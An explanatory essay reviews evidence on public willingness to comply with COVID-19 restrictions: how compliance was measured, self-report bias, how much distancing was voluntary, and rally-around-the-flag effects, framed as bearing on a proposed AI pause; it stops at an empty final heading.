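# Public willingness to bear costs during COVID-19, and what it implies for an AI pause

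## What people were asked to give up, and how their willingness is measured

COVID-19 is an infectious respiratory disease that spread around the world in early 2020. Vaccines did not arrive until the end of that year, so governments relied on changing how people behaved, through lockdowns, closures of schools and businesses, distancing rules and mask rules. Researchers call these restrictions non-pharmaceutical interventions. By April 2020, governments had asked or ordered about half the world's population, more than 3.9 billion people, to stay at home. Most people complied at first. Over the next two years, some forms of willingness to comply declined, some held steady and others grew, and researchers still disagree about why.

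The COVID-19 record matters outside public health because other shared dangers may also call for sacrifices. One proposed precaution is an AI pause, which would halt development of the most capable AI systems for a set time or until a condition is met. It too would require people to give things up now to prevent a harm that may never come.

### The restrictions and their price

*Engagement with protective behaviours in the UK during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Smith, Potts and colleagues, 2022) gives the dates of Britain's measures. A hand-washing campaign began on 2 February 2020, the government urged people to limit social contact on 16 March, and the first lockdown started on 23 March. As those rules eased over the summer, England made masks compulsory on public transport (15 June), in shops (24 July) and in restaurants (24 September). A second national lockdown followed in November 2020 and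 a third in the first months of 2021. England dropped all its rules on social contact and masks on 19 July 2021, brought back masks and working from home when the Omicron variant spread that winter, and lifted those rules in early 2022. Sweden, by contrast, kept much of its society open, while Australia and New Zealand tried for a time to stop local transmission altogether.

How much people gave up depended on the rule and on the person. Workplace closures took income from people who could not work from home. Limits on gatherings kept people from friends and relatives. At their peak, school closures disrupted the education of some 1.6 billion students. Isolating with symptoms could cost a week's wages, while a mask cost very little. *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) treats distancing as a heavy burden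 that may grow over time, and mask wearing as a light one that people get used to.

### Compliance as a public good

A public good is something people can enjoy whether or not they helped pay for it. Compliance, meaning following a rule or recommendation, is partly a public good. In an invented example, staying home for a week costs a young waiter £400 in wages. It also lowers his risk of falling ill, which is worth £50 to him, and prevents infections that would have cost other people £1,000. If he stays home, society gains £650 overall, but he loses £350. If he thinks only of himself, he goes to work and hopes that others stay home.

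Rules differ a lot in how much they benefit the person following them and how much they benefit others. Avoiding a crowded bar protects the person who avoids it, while isolating after a positive test does almost nothing for the person isolating, who already has the virus. *Satisfaction with pandemic management and compliance with public health measures* argues that people's own reasons to comply can also weaken because they feel the short-term burdens of a strict lockdown more directly than its later benefits, such as hospitals that still function.

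A selfish person can vote for a lockdown and then break it without contradicting himself. He benefits a good deal when everyone else complies, but would rather avoid the effort of complying.

### Support, compliance and ability

So approval and behaviour need to be measured separately. Support means approving of a measure, whether or not one follows it. Ability to comply means having the money, housing and kind of job that let a person follow a rule without unbearable hardship. A person can have any one of support, ability and compliance without the other two. A care worker with no sick pay may think isolation entirely right but still go to work with a cough because the rent is due. A bar owner may think the closure foolish, shut for fear of losing his licence, and go bankrupt. A retired lawyer with savings and a garden could comfortably stay home all winter, but may think the whole thing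 overblown and keep hosting dinners. A survey that asks only about behaviour would count both the care worker and the lawyer simply as non-compliant.

Dutch data show a gap between support and compliance. Gootjes, de Wit and colleagues (2025) asked the same people about both in *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence*. At the end of 2020, support was high and nearly equal for every measure in the survey. Compliance was high for wearing masks on public transport and avoiding crowds, but much lower for keeping 1.5 metres apart. Support and compliance also varied differently between groups. People with the least education supported distancing a little less than those with a mid-level education, but reported doing it slightly more. Older people supported every measure more than younger people did, but were less likely to get tested or stay at home when they had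 symptoms.

Sternberg, of the Technical University of Munich, separates compliance in public, such as keeping a distance from strangers, from compliance in private, such as giving up gatherings with friends. The police can mostly see only the public kind.

### The instruments

Researchers most often follow a population by putting the same questions to a fresh sample every week or two, a method called repeated cross-sectional surveys. Smith and colleagues used 64 of these surveys, each with about 2,000 people from commercial online panels, between February 2020 and January 2022. Such surveys track the average well but cannot show which people changed their behaviour. If frequent hand-washing falls from 90% to 85%, one person in twenty may have stopped, or one in ten may have stopped while one in twenty started. Wording can also make a trend appear. The share of people who told Smith and colleagues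 that they washed their hands frequently stayed at 85 to 90%, but in a separate survey, the share who reported "improving" their personal hygiene fell steadily from May 2020 to January 2022. Both can be true, because a person who keeps up a habit is no longer improving it.

Panels survey the same people repeatedly, so they can show how individuals change, but the people who keep responding may differ from those who drop out. The Dutch study drew on a cohort with 21 survey rounds, and Gootjes and colleagues analysed 20,475 people who had answered in at least two of six selected rounds. Of these, 63% had higher education, compared with 34% of the Dutch population, and 5% were under 30, compared with 19%. People who lose patience with the rules may well stop answering questionnaires about them, which would make willingness look steadier in a panel than it was.

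Mobility data, the aggregated location records of mobile phones, do not depend on people reporting their behaviour honestly. *Mask Wearing and Control of SARS-CoV-2 Transmission in the United States* uses Google's measure of time spent at home, which compares each period with a baseline from January and early February 2020 and covers only users who had opted into location history. The company Unacast graded American counties on the fall in distance travelled, in non-essential visits and in "human encounters". *Association of social distancing and face mask use with risk of COVID-19* explains that an encounter means two devices being within 50 metres and an hour of each other, so it does not require two people to meet. The data do not show whether people hugged or wore a mask. They also cannot separate willingness from opportunity, because visits to restaurants fall when restaurants are shut,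 even if people still want to go.

Researchers also run experiments on imagined restrictions. Respondents rate or choose between policies that vary at random in features such as length, severity and lives saved. The random variation lets researchers attribute a difference in approval to the feature that varied, more cleanly than they could with repeated surveys or phone records. But respondents give up nothing by agreeing to a hypothetical three-month lockdown, so these experiments are better evidence of support than of what people would do in the tenth week of a real one.

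These measures are hard to interpret without knowing what the rules were at the time. If people went out more in June than in April, they may have cared less, or the government may have loosened its restrictions. Researchers usually compare rules using the stringency index of the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, a project that coded governments' policies day by day. The index covers nine items: closures of schools, workplaces and public transport, cancelled events, limits on gatherings, stay-at-home rules, limits on domestic and on international travel, and public information campaigns. Coders rate each item from no measure to the strictest, and the index is the simple average of these ratings after each is rescaled to run from 0 to 100. It excludes mask rules. Petherick and colleagues used the tracker's data to control for the strength of policy, so that they could measure changes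 in behaviour beyond what the rules themselves would predict. The index doesn't measure how strictly governments enforced their rules, and it gives cancelled events the same weight as closed schools.

### Whether people overstate their compliance

Governments relied heavily on people's reports of their own behavior. *Reporting on one's behavior* (Hansen, Larsen and Gundersen, 2021) describes how survey results informed a decision to keep Denmark in lockdown. After the first wave, the share of people who reported cleaning their hands more than ten times a day fell from 73% to 63%, and reported social contact rose. Such reports may be distorted by social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good.

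The standard check on self-reported compliance is a list experiment. Respondents see several statements and report only how many apply to them, not which ones. One group's list contains an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the groups' average counts estimates the share of people it applies to, without anyone having to admit it individually. In Germany, Munzert and Selb (2020), in *Can we directly survey adherence to non-pharmaceutical interventions?*, added "I have met with friends or acquaintances" to a list of four other statements in late April and early May 2020, when every German state had told people to keep such meetings to a minimum. The average count was 2.01 without the extra statement and 2.29 with it, so about 28% had met friends or acquaintances. Of a third group, asked directly, 22% said they had. The 6-point gap has a standard error of 4 points, so it could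 easily be due to chance.

Danish list experiments in late March 2020 found even less under-reporting of non-compliance. They asked more than 5,000 people about hugging or kissing someone outside the immediate family, visiting friends and attending large gatherings. Across these behaviours combined, the lists and the direct questions gave almost the same rate of non-compliance, and the data ruled out a gap of more than 5.5 percentage points.

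*How much do survey estimates of compliance with COVID-19 advice depend on...* (Timmons, McGinnity and colleagues, 2020) reports a list experiment with 1,800 people in Ireland. Reported hand-washing was 91% with the standard question and 81% with the list. For distancing, the figures were 92% and 88%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This roughly agrees with the Danish study, whose lists covered only social contact. The effect was larger when the Irish survey used statements of the form "I don't always...". Reported distancing then dropped to 79% when people answered directly and to 71% with the list. Some of that drop may have little to do with shame, since many respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown.

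Wording a question so that it is easier to admit breaking the rules increases admissions more than hiding individual answers does. *A guilt-free strategy increases self-reported non-compliance with COVID-19 preventive measures* (Daoust, Bélanger and colleagues, 2021) surveyed about 1,000 people in each of twelve countries, mostly in mid-June 2020. Half were asked a yes-or-no question about four risky activities. The other half first read that some people had carried on with various activities and that others wanted to change but could not, and they could answer "occasionally" or "only when necessary" as well as yes or no. Admitted non-compliance was higher in the second group in 47 of 48 comparisons, on average by 9 percentage points for going without a mask and by 16 for having friends or family over.

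These figures probably overstate the dishonesty somewhat. Three of the four softer answers counted as non-compliance, compared with one of two in the plain version. In a parallel Canadian survey, the same format raised reports of rule-breaking by about 10 points, but it also raised reports of activities the government had not banned by about 3 points, so part of the effect comes from the format alone. Having guests at home, where the gap was widest, was also generally allowed at the time. In the German study, a later question asked how often people had met friends in the past week, and 47% reported doing so, far above the list estimate. Kreuter and Presser, in a commentary on Munzert and Selb, point out that this question did not mention the pandemic, so some respondents may have counted video calls.

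The gaps are much larger in some poorer countries. *Unmasking the truth* compares direct answers about mask wearing with list experiments and finds that the direct answers overstated compliance by 20 percentage points in Bangladesh, almost 30 in Nigeria and almost 40 in Kenya.

Honest people can also be wrong, because they rarely count how often they wash their hands. Hansen and colleagues asked 1,001 Danes whether they had cleaned their hands more or less than a given number of times the day before, and then how many times exactly. Those who had seen the number 3 reported 10.9 times on average, while those who had seen 30 reported 18.1. That an arbitrary number could raise the average by two thirds suggests that people remembered little about how often they had cleaned their hands. Reported close contacts changed much less, from 6.7 people when the given number was 3 to 8.7 when it was 15.

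The best test would be to watch people, but researchers seldom did. Davies, Mowbray and colleagues (2022), in *A systematic review of observational methods used to quantify personal protective behaviours*, began with 27,279 papers on protective behaviour during the pandemic and found 48 that had observed it directly. They also collected 21 studies, on any infectious disease, that compared observation with self-report. In some settings, self-reports were up to five times too high. American home-care nurses reported 99% hand hygiene, but observers recorded 46%. Nearly all of this evidence is about hand hygiene among health workers, however, and only three of the studies date from the pandemic. None looked at distancing. In the one pandemic study that covered masks, at two Thai hospitals, observers saw more correct mask wearing than people had reported.

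Self-reports are therefore safer for comparing groups than for measuring how many people complied. A reported level is best read as an upper limit. In the richer countries where self-reports have been tested, a reported 90% for distancing could mean anything from the low 70s to 90%, and counts of routine acts such as hand-washing mean very little. Daoust and colleagues found no reliable difference by age, gender or education in the effect of their softer question, although in Ireland the list experiment lowered reported hand-washing more among men than among women. Differences between countries also remain under the more anonymous list method. *Comparative experimental evidence on compliance with social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Becher, Stegmueller and colleagues, 2020) used it in nine countries and found that compliance varied systematically with COVID-19 deaths and with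 the strictness of lockdowns.

Trends over time are harder to judge, and most of the dispute about the pandemic is about them. If people always exaggerated their compliance by the same amount, the trend would still be accurate. But the Danish, German and twelve-country tests all date from March to June 2020, when people were probably most ashamed of breaking the rules. If admitting it became easier later, reported compliance would have fallen even if behaviour hadn't changed. In the data that Petherick and colleagues assembled, survey answers about distancing followed much the same curve as phone records through 2020. Phone records provide no such independent check on mask-wearing, hand-washing or what people did in each other's homes.

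## Why most people complied at the start

In the last week of March 2020, British adults averaged 2.8 contacts a day, 74% fewer than the 10.8 found by a pre-pandemic survey with matching questions. The lower figure comes from *Quantifying the impact of physical distance measures on the transmission of COVID-19* (Jarvis, Van Zandvoort and colleagues, 2020). Its survey began on 24 March, the day after the lockdown started, and asked 1,356 adults to list everyone they had touched, or exchanged at least a few words with in person, the day before. The earlier survey was some thirteen years old, but a more recent British study gave nearly the same number, 10.5.

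Backer, Mollema and colleagues (2021) had a better baseline for the Netherlands. For *Impact of physical distancing measures against COVID-19 on contacts and mixing patterns*, they resurveyed people who had already reported their contacts in 2016–17. In April 2020 respondents met 3.5 people a day from outside their household, down 76% from 14.9 before. On a given day 42% met nobody from outside the household, up from 5%. Backer and colleagues also cite falls of 86% in Wuhan and 88% in Shanghai, though the Wuhan respondents had to recall a normal weekday from the end of 2019.

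Surveys that asked about rules and habits also found high compliance and support. *Early public adherence with and support for stay-at-home COVID-19 mitigation strategies* (Czeisler, Howard and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 5,573 adults in the United States and Australia in the first week of April. It found that 81.8% said they were in quarantine or spending most of their time at home, and 90.1% thought a compulsory stay-at-home order was warranted. *A longitudinal study of COVID-19 preventive behavior fatigue in Hong Kong* (Kim, Kwok and colleagues, 2023) found that in late March 96.5% of respondents wore a mask always or most of the time and 81.1% avoided social gatherings, but only 52.9% avoided public places and public transport. Evidence from poorer countries is thinner. *MAROCOVID*, an online survey of 14,157 Moroccans ten days after their lockdown began, found that 63.2% had adopted more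 than five recommended behaviours, but 86% of the respondents had a university degree.

High average compliance left room for many small breaches. In *Social determinants of health related to stay-at-home order adherence*, a survey of a few hundred people in Mississippi and Louisiana, 60.1% had visited the home of a friend, neighbour or relative during April 2020, when both states had stay-at-home orders. A single visit that month counted, so someone in that 60% could still have cut their contacts by three quarters.

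### What planners had assumed

The best-known forecasts of the time came from a modelling group at Imperial College London, whose work informed British policy. In *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, published on 16 March, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) assumed that 70% of people with symptoms would isolate at home, that 50% of households would quarantine when a member fell ill, and that 75% of people over 70 would follow advice to keep away from others. They gave no compliance rate for distancing by the whole population, and instead assumed how far contacts would fall. They called their assumptions "largely conservative (i.e. pessimistic)". Nine days later, the Imperial College COVID-19 Response Team's *Planning scenarios for the next 6 months* (2020) gave a worse and a better case alongside the central one.

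| Assumption | Poor compliance | Central | Good compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households that keep to a 14-day quarantine | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Fall in contacts outside home, school and work | 66% | 75% | 90% |
| Fall in workplace contacts | 25% | 25% | 50% |

To compare these with what people did, we have to subtract contacts at home from the British total. In the survey by Jarvis and colleagues, 57.6% of the remaining contacts were at home, compared with 33.7% before the pandemic. Contacts outside the home therefore fell from about 7.2 a day to about 1.2, a drop of roughly 83%. That figure combines work and leisure, and the central scenario had workplace contacts falling by only a quarter. The public therefore did better than the central scenario and came closer to the good one. Among working people in the respondents' households, 54% had not gone in to work during the previous week.

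The planners were too optimistic about people who were ill. In *Pandemic fatigue?*, an opinion piece from January 2021, Reicher and Drury put compliance with the strict general rules at over 90%, "to the surprise of many". Some in Britain had argued for delaying the lockdown because people would tire of it. But Reicher and Drury put self-isolation among people with the virus and their contacts at about 18%, and blamed a lack of money and space. That estimate comes from later in 2020, so it isn't a direct test of the 70% that planners assumed in March, but the gap is very large. British planners had some warning. *Potential effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) on a COVID-19 epidemic* (26 February 2020) predicted more resistance if the burdens were unequal, and pointed out that people on low incomes who lost their wages might be unable to pay for food and heating.

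Ferguson and colleagues thought it "highly likely" that people would change their behaviour a good deal without orders. Their much-quoted forecast of 510,000 deaths in Great Britain assumed that the government did nothing and nobody changed their behaviour, a case they called unlikely.

### How much was voluntary

A county with many deaths is likely to have both frightened residents and a lockdown order, so a simple comparison of places with and without orders attributes some of the effect of fear to the orders. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) tried to separate the two effects using phone-location records of customer visits to 2.25 million American businesses between 1 March and 16 May.

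One study compared visits to businesses in the same commuting zone, an area within which people travel to work, but on different sides of a state or county border. For example, Moline and Rock Island are in Illinois, which issued a stay-at-home order on 20 March. Davenport and Bettendorf, just across the border in Iowa, never had one. People in all four towns faced much the same outbreak, so the difference in visits between the two sides is a reasonable estimate of the order's effect.

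The regression models the logarithm of a business's weekly visits. Each business gets its own constant, which removes lasting differences between businesses, such as a supermarket and a florist. Each commuting zone also gets its own constant for each week, which removes whatever affected the whole zone that week, including the general level of fear. The estimated drop in visits from a stay-at-home order is more than 70 log points, or about half, without the commuting-zone constants, and a little over 7% with them.

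Total visits fell by 60% between the start of March and the low point in the week of 12 April, and Goolsbee and Syverson attribute only about 7 percentage points of this to the orders. Much of the fall came before most orders took effect. A shop under an order lost about a tenth more of its visits than a similar shop across the border. This estimate was almost the same whether Goolsbee and Syverson used only borders where one side never had an order or only borders where the two sides' orders began at different times. Lifting the orders also had little effect, raising visits by 5%, compared with a fall of 8% when governments imposed them.

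This is the strongest evidence that early distancing was mostly voluntary, but it covers only trips to businesses and leaves out factories and private homes. The design also misses any effect an order had on both sides of a border. If the Illinois order convinced people in Iowa that the danger was serious, the model would count the shared drop in trips as a change across the whole zone that week, not as an effect of the order. Goolsbee and Syverson call their estimate an upper bound because shoppers who crossed into a county without an order would inflate it, though they found no sign of this in the distances customers travelled. Alarm that spread across the border would bias the estimate downward.

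Studies of employment reached different answers. Goolsbee and Syverson cite Gupta and colleagues, who attributed 60% of the fall in American employment to state distancing policies but could not rule out that the fall had begun earlier. They also cite Aum and colleagues, who found that employment collapsed in South Korea without a large lockdown.

Sweden imposed lighter restrictions than Denmark, where the government shut down much of public life, although the virus had spread about as much in both countries. *Social distancing laws cause only small losses of economic activity during the COVID-19 pandemic in Scandinavia* (Sheridan, Andersen and colleagues, 2020) compared spending in the two countries using customer transactions at a large bank. Spending fell by about 25% in Sweden and by about 4 percentage points more in Denmark. The pattern by age suggests that the Danish shutdown cut spending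 further among people at low risk from the virus, while people at high risk spent more than they would have without the shutdown, probably because the virus was less widespread.

The Swedish and American results agree well, but the studies measured spending and shop visits, which are only rough guides to how many people someone meets. Swedish authorities also gave a good deal of advice and banned large gatherings, so the voluntary response there includes people doing what officials asked.

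How much people held back voluntarily also depended on what they were giving up. Jarvis and colleagues asked people about their plans for the week the British government closed pubs and restaurants. Of 271 people who had planned to go to a restaurant, 100 decided not to go and 118 had their plans cancelled. Of 366 who had planned to go to a pub, only 24 decided not to go, 119 had their plans cancelled and 105 went.

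Lockdowns can still be useful, as Syverson himself points out in an article from Chicago Booth, his business school. Like the waiter in the earlier example, a person who weighs only his own risk will do too little to protect everyone else.

### Fear, concern for others and the law

Fear of infection is the best-supported explanation for early compliance. Goolsbee and Syverson found that customers visited businesses less where more people had died locally, even within a single commuting zone. Taken at face value, their estimate implies that the rise in deaths cut visits by about 30%, half the total fall. Customers also moved from busy shops to quieter ones in the same trade, though no order required it. The study's phone records can't show whether customers feared for themselves or for others, such as a parent.

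Local deaths don't fully explain early compliance either. By 8 April, New York City had 4,571 deaths, Los Angeles had 198 and Australia had 45. Yet support for stay-at-home orders ranged only from 88.9% to 93.1% across the samples that Czeisler and colleagues surveyed. Australians were presumably reacting to what they expected, or to news from Italy and New York.

Many people who stayed home did not think they were in much danger themselves. Only 26% of the British adults in the contact survey thought they were likely to catch the virus, and 48% thought it would be serious for them if they did. *Behaviours and attitudes in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Perrotta, Grow and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 71,612 people, recruited through Facebook advertisements, in seven European countries and the United States. It asked how much of a threat the virus posed to them, their family, their local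 community, their country and the world, and rescaled the answers to run from 0 to 1. They rated the threat to the world on average 51% higher than the threat to themselves. The median rating among 18- to 24-year-olds was 0.35 for themselves and 0.53 for their family, while among people over 65 it was 0.57 for both.

The contact figures also fit the idea that young people complied largely to protect others. British adults under 30 cut their contacts by 75%, and those over 70 by 74%, although the disease was far more dangerous to the old. But closing pubs and offices would produce the same pattern. Backer and colleagues' Dutch survey helps to separate the two explanations because they repeated it in June, after the Netherlands had reopened most places. People in their seventies were still meeting 65% fewer people than before the pandemic, but people in their twenties were meeting only 43%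 fewer. So concern for others probably did less to keep the young at home than the April figures suggest, although 43% is still a large reduction for people at little personal risk.

Experiments can test the motive more directly. Jordan, Yoeli and Rand (2021), in *Don't get it or don't spread it*, showed Americans messages that stressed the benefits of prevention to themselves, to the public or to both, and then asked how they intended to behave. In the first studies, on 14–16 March 2020, the public message worked better than the personal one, and adding the personal benefits to it did not help. In further studies in the second half of April, all three messages worked about equally well, and the researchers revised their conclusion. The early advantage may have been a fluke, or it may have disappeared because by April everyone had heard both arguments many times. In both periods, people who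 saw a large threat to the public had stronger intentions to take precautions than people who saw a large threat to themselves, but that is only a correlation. The studies also measured intentions rather than actual behaviour.

The evidence that people comply because others do is mostly indirect. Surveys link seeing others comply with complying oneself, but careful people may have careful friends, or assume that everyone behaves as they do. Reicher and Drury argue that seeing others break the rules can also reduce compliance. News reports focus on house parties because families staying at home aren't newsworthy, and viewers who conclude that most people are breaking the rules may start to break them too. This is plausible, but their article doesn't test it.

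Identification with one's community is another common explanation, but the research on it is weak. *Social Cohesion and COVID-19* (Ware, 2024) reviewed 100 studies, 13 of which used cohesion to explain compliance. Studies generally report that more cohesive groups took more precautions. But some researchers measured cohesion by trust in neighbours, some by shared identity, and some by how often people met, which distancing was meant to reduce. Ware concludes that these weaknesses greatly limit the quality of the whole literature.

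The law had a small direct effect on how much Americans shopped, but it moved customers from bars and restaurants to grocers and from "nonessential" businesses to "essential" ones. The Dutch figures also suggest that a government could reduce contact a lot without confining people to their homes. The Netherlands closed schools, restaurants and places of entertainment but only advised people to work from home and keep their distance, and contacts outside the household still fell by 76%. The British fall was 83% under a stay-at-home order, by the rough calculation above. The two surveys differ too much for the seven-point gap to mean much; the Dutch one, for example, included children.

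The order of events in Britain can't show why most people complied. The government had given official advice for a week before the lockdown order, and people had already been keeping their distance for several days when the order came. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* credits the "Stay At Home" campaign with maximising compliance in the first lockdown, but the slogan, the law and the rising death toll all reached people at about the same time. People also learn from a law how serious the government thinks a danger is and what everyone else is about to do, so part of the law's effect may come from fear and the expectation that others will comply.

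### What was unusual about the first weeks

The danger was new and easy to see. In Perrotta and colleagues' data, people rated the threat of COVID-19 to themselves about 49% higher than that of influenza, and the threat to their country 64% higher. Perceived threat rose sharply in Britain and the United States in late March but had fallen close to its starting level by mid-April, while in Germany it declined slowly throughout. The link between danger and behaviour is the best tested part of this explanation, because Goolsbee and Syverson could compare places with more and fewer deaths in the same week.

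The demand also fell on nearly everyone at once, which probably made it feel fairer and made it easier to count on others to comply. Approval of many governments was rising at the same time. The importance of a universal demand is an inference, because nobody could compare the spring of 2020 with a similar one in which only some people had to stay home.

Most people also expected the disruption to be short. When Czeisler and colleagues asked respondents when COVID-19 would stop affecting their daily lives, the average answers fell between mid-June and mid-August 2020. Three weeks before the survey, Ferguson and colleagues had warned that strict measures might have to last until a vaccine arrived, "potentially 18 months or more". The survey did not test whether expecting a short disruption made people more likely to comply, and another of its results suggests that some people's support did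 not depend on that expectation. Among those who supported stay-at-home orders, 38% wanted them to last until health or government officials judged it safe to lift them, with no fixed end date.

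## The early rise in support for governments

In many countries, public support for the government rose in the weeks when people began to stay at home. Political scientists call a short-run rise in support for those in power during a crisis a rally-around-the-flag effect, or rally effect. The American political scientist John Mueller proposed the idea in 1970, in *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson*. He expected presidents to gain support from events that were international, involved the United States and its president directly, and were "specific, dramatic, and sharply focused". After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Gallup's approval rating for George W. Bush rose from 51% to 90% within two weeks.

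There are two classic explanations for the rise in support. One is that people under threat feel more attached to their nation and come to see its leader as a national symbol rather than a party politician. The other is that voters take their cues from other politicians. Opposition leaders hold back their criticism in a crisis, so journalists have no conflict to report and voters hear little against the government. If attachment to the nation drives the rise, trust should also increase in institutions such as the courts, which don't belong to the governing party. If the opposition's silence matters most, the gain in support should be small where politicians keep arguing, and elsewhere it should shrink once the arguments resume.

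A pandemic doesn't fit Mueller's conditions well. A virus isn't an enemy people can hate, and an outbreak has no clear first or last day. The government's response also costs voters money, while they can't see its main benefit, the illnesses it prevents. But a lockdown announcement is sharply focused, because a leader makes it on television and daily life changes across the country within days. Many studies of rallies in 2020 therefore look for a jump in support around the date of the announcement.

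### Lockdowns or rising infections

*The effect of COVID‐19 lockdowns on political support* (Bol, Giani and colleagues, 2020) uses an online survey that happened to be running in 15 Western European countries from 2 March to 3 April, with about 1,000 people in each. Seven of the countries began a national lockdown during those weeks. The polling company sent invitations in batches, so some people answered before their country's lockdown and others after. If only chance decided who answered when, the two groups would otherwise have held the same views on average, so any difference between them would come from whatever changed at the lockdown.

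The model, slightly simplified, is:

support = α + β × lockdown + γ × deaths + ψ × day + country + error

"Lockdown" is 1 for people who answered after the lockdown and 0 for the rest, so β is the jump in support. "Deaths" is the number of COVID-19 deaths the country had reported by then. "Day" is the number of days since 2 March and removes any steady trend, and the country term removes lasting differences between countries.

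The share of people intending to vote for the party of the prime minister or president rose by about 4 percentage points, and the share for all governing parties rose by 6. Trust in government and satisfaction with democracy each rose by about 3% of the answer scale. Left–right views did not change, and there is no obvious reason why a lockdown would change them. Bol and colleagues also found no jump when they used the dates of school or workplace closures, and almost never found one with dates picked at random.

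They concluded that voters were rewarding governments for a necessary decision. They argued that if the health crisis itself had caused a rally, support should have risen with time or with the number of deaths, and neither had a statistically significant effect. That conclusion seems too quick, because deaths come weeks after infections, and Europeans in March were following the news from Italy as well as their own country's figures.

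The before-and-after comparison can mislead if something else was changing at the same time, as many things were in March 2020. Suppose trust rose by half a point a day for twenty days as the virus spread, and a lockdown halfway through had no effect. People who answered after the lockdown would still be 5 points more trusting on average than those who answered before it. The "day" term adjusts for a steady rise like this. But if trust rose fastest around the date of the lockdown and then levelled off, part of the rise would still look like a jump caused by the lockdown.

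The mix of people who answer can also change. People sent home from work have more time for questionnaires, and those who reply right away may differ from those who reply late. Bol and colleagues found that the two groups were very similar in age, gender, education and interest in politics, so this is probably the smaller problem.

Schraff (2020), in *Political trust during the Covid‐19 pandemic*, analysed a Dutch household survey from March 2020. After accounting for trends over time, the study no longer found an effect of the lockdown on political trust, but the link between rising infections and trust remained. Schraff's explanation is that collective fear makes people cling to existing institutions and stop judging them in the usual way.

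Oude Groeniger, Noordzij and colleagues (2021), in *Dutch COVID-19 lockdown measures increased trust in government and trust in science*, reached the opposite conclusion about the same country. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group exposed to an event with the change in an unexposed group. This design works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel, which is hard to be sure of while infections are rising fast. The effect they found was larger among people at higher risk of serious illness, which fits fear at least as well as gratitude for a good policy. Hegewald and Schraff, in *Who rallies around the flag?*, likewise found that the Dutch rally was strongest among older people and absent among the young.

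*Social and political trust diverge during a crisis* cites research from Sweden, which had no lockdown, in which trust in institutions rose even among people politically distant from the ruling parties. Lockdowns alone therefore don't explain the rise in support. Fear alone doesn't explain it either, since the same article cites an experiment in four European countries in which messages about COVID-19 lowered political trust.

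### The jump at the announcement

Madsen, Mikkelsen and colleagues, in *Nedlukningen af Danmark styrkede lediges tillid til de politiske institutioner*, studied people who had unusually little reason to rally behind the government. They were unemployed members of a Danish insurance fund for mainly blue-collar workers. They already had little trust in the government, and a lockdown would make it harder for them to find work. The survey went out on 9 March 2020. Two days later, Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen announced that much of the country would close. Denmark had not yet had a COVID-19 death.

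The researchers received 852 answers before the announcement and 1,273 after it. Average trust in Frederiksen's administration rose from 4.16 to 5.57 on a 0–10 scale and stayed higher until the survey ended on 30 March. Over the same period, the share who expected to find a job within two months fell from 52% to 46%. Trust in the courts also rose, though they had played no part in the decision, and this fits the first of the classic explanations. But the second fits too because, as Madsen and colleagues note, every party in the Danish parliament backed the lockdown.

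The Danish rise was 14% of the scale, while the seven-country study found about 3%. Part of the gap may come from how Bol and colleagues dated the lockdowns. They counted Denmark's from 18 March, so Danes who answered in the week after Frederiksen's announcement were in the "before" group. Dating can't explain the whole gap, because the effect was positive but not statistically significant when they used announcement dates for all the countries. Their definition of a lockdown, which requires people to stay at home unless they have a valid reason to go out, also fits the Netherlands poorly, because the Dutch government relied largely on advice.

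Satherley, Zubielevitch and colleagues (2022), in *Political attitude change over time following COVID-19 lockdown*, used a much larger sample, a national survey that about 42,000 people in New Zealand answered on different days over a year. They compared answers from just before and just after 23 March 2020, when Jacinda Ardern, the prime minister, announced a strict national lockdown. Satisfaction with the government jumped by 1.14 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and trust in politicians by 0.44 on a scale from 1 to 7. Their model let attitudes follow a curve on each side of the date, so a gradual rise is less likely to be mistaken for a jump than in a model with a straight trend line. An earlier comparison, which covered only the first 18 days of that lockdown, had also found more trust in the government than before the pandemic.

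One weakness is that some of the later respondents came from a different source than the earlier ones, because the researchers began recruiting through Facebook on 4 April and added more than 4,700 participants. This matters less for the jump on 23 March than for the months that followed.

Roccato, Colloca and colleagues (2021), in *Coping with the COVID‐19 pandemic through institutional trust*, analysed answers from the same 1,070 Italian adults in May–June 2019, April 2020 and October 2020. Between the first two rounds, trust rose in national political institutions, such as parliament, and in neutral ones, such as the judiciary and the police. Average trust in the European Union and the United Nations did not rise. We would expect this pattern if the threat drew people closer to their own nation. But the first two rounds were almost a year apart, so other changes in Italian politics may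 also have affected trust.

A slow build-up of infections is unlikely to fully explain the sudden jumps in Denmark and New Zealand. But someone who trusted Ardern more on 24 March may have approved of her decision or just been frightened by it, and the surveys don't show which. What governments did probably mattered, as Bol and colleagues argue, but it probably would have mattered much less without the fear, as Schraff argues.

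### Why some governments gained little

Support rose on average across the seven countries, but it may not have risen in every one. Bol and colleagues included France, and their result hardly changed when they left out any one country, but that doesn't show that Emmanuel Macron, the French president, gained support. Satherley and colleagues cite a study that found no rally in France at the beginning of the pandemic and suggest that political polarisation helps to explain why.

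Partisanship weakened the rally in support in Florida, where Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor, launched a "Safer at Home" campaign. In a study of Florida voters, 83% of Democrats but only 52% of Republicans thought COVID-19 was a bigger threat to public health than to the economy. DeSantis was therefore asking for sacrifices from supporters who were less convinced of the danger, while the most worried voters belonged to the other party.

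Denmark and Canada both fit the explanation that governments gained support because opposition parties didn't criticize them. In Denmark, every party backed the lockdown. In Canada, as Bol and colleagues note, researchers found unusual agreement between the parties and growing support for the government. A comparison of so few places can't rule out other causes, such as how well each government handled the outbreak.

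Leaders who are already popular also have less room to gain support. Franklin Roosevelt's approval was 72% before the attack on Pearl Harbor and rose by only 12 points, while Bush's rose by 39 points in 2001. In New Zealand, people who had voted for Ardern's Labour Party didn't become more supportive of it after the announcement, probably because their support was already near the top of the scale. The failures to gain support in polarised places are more striking, because a government that half the country dislikes has a lot of room to gain.

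### How long the gains lasted

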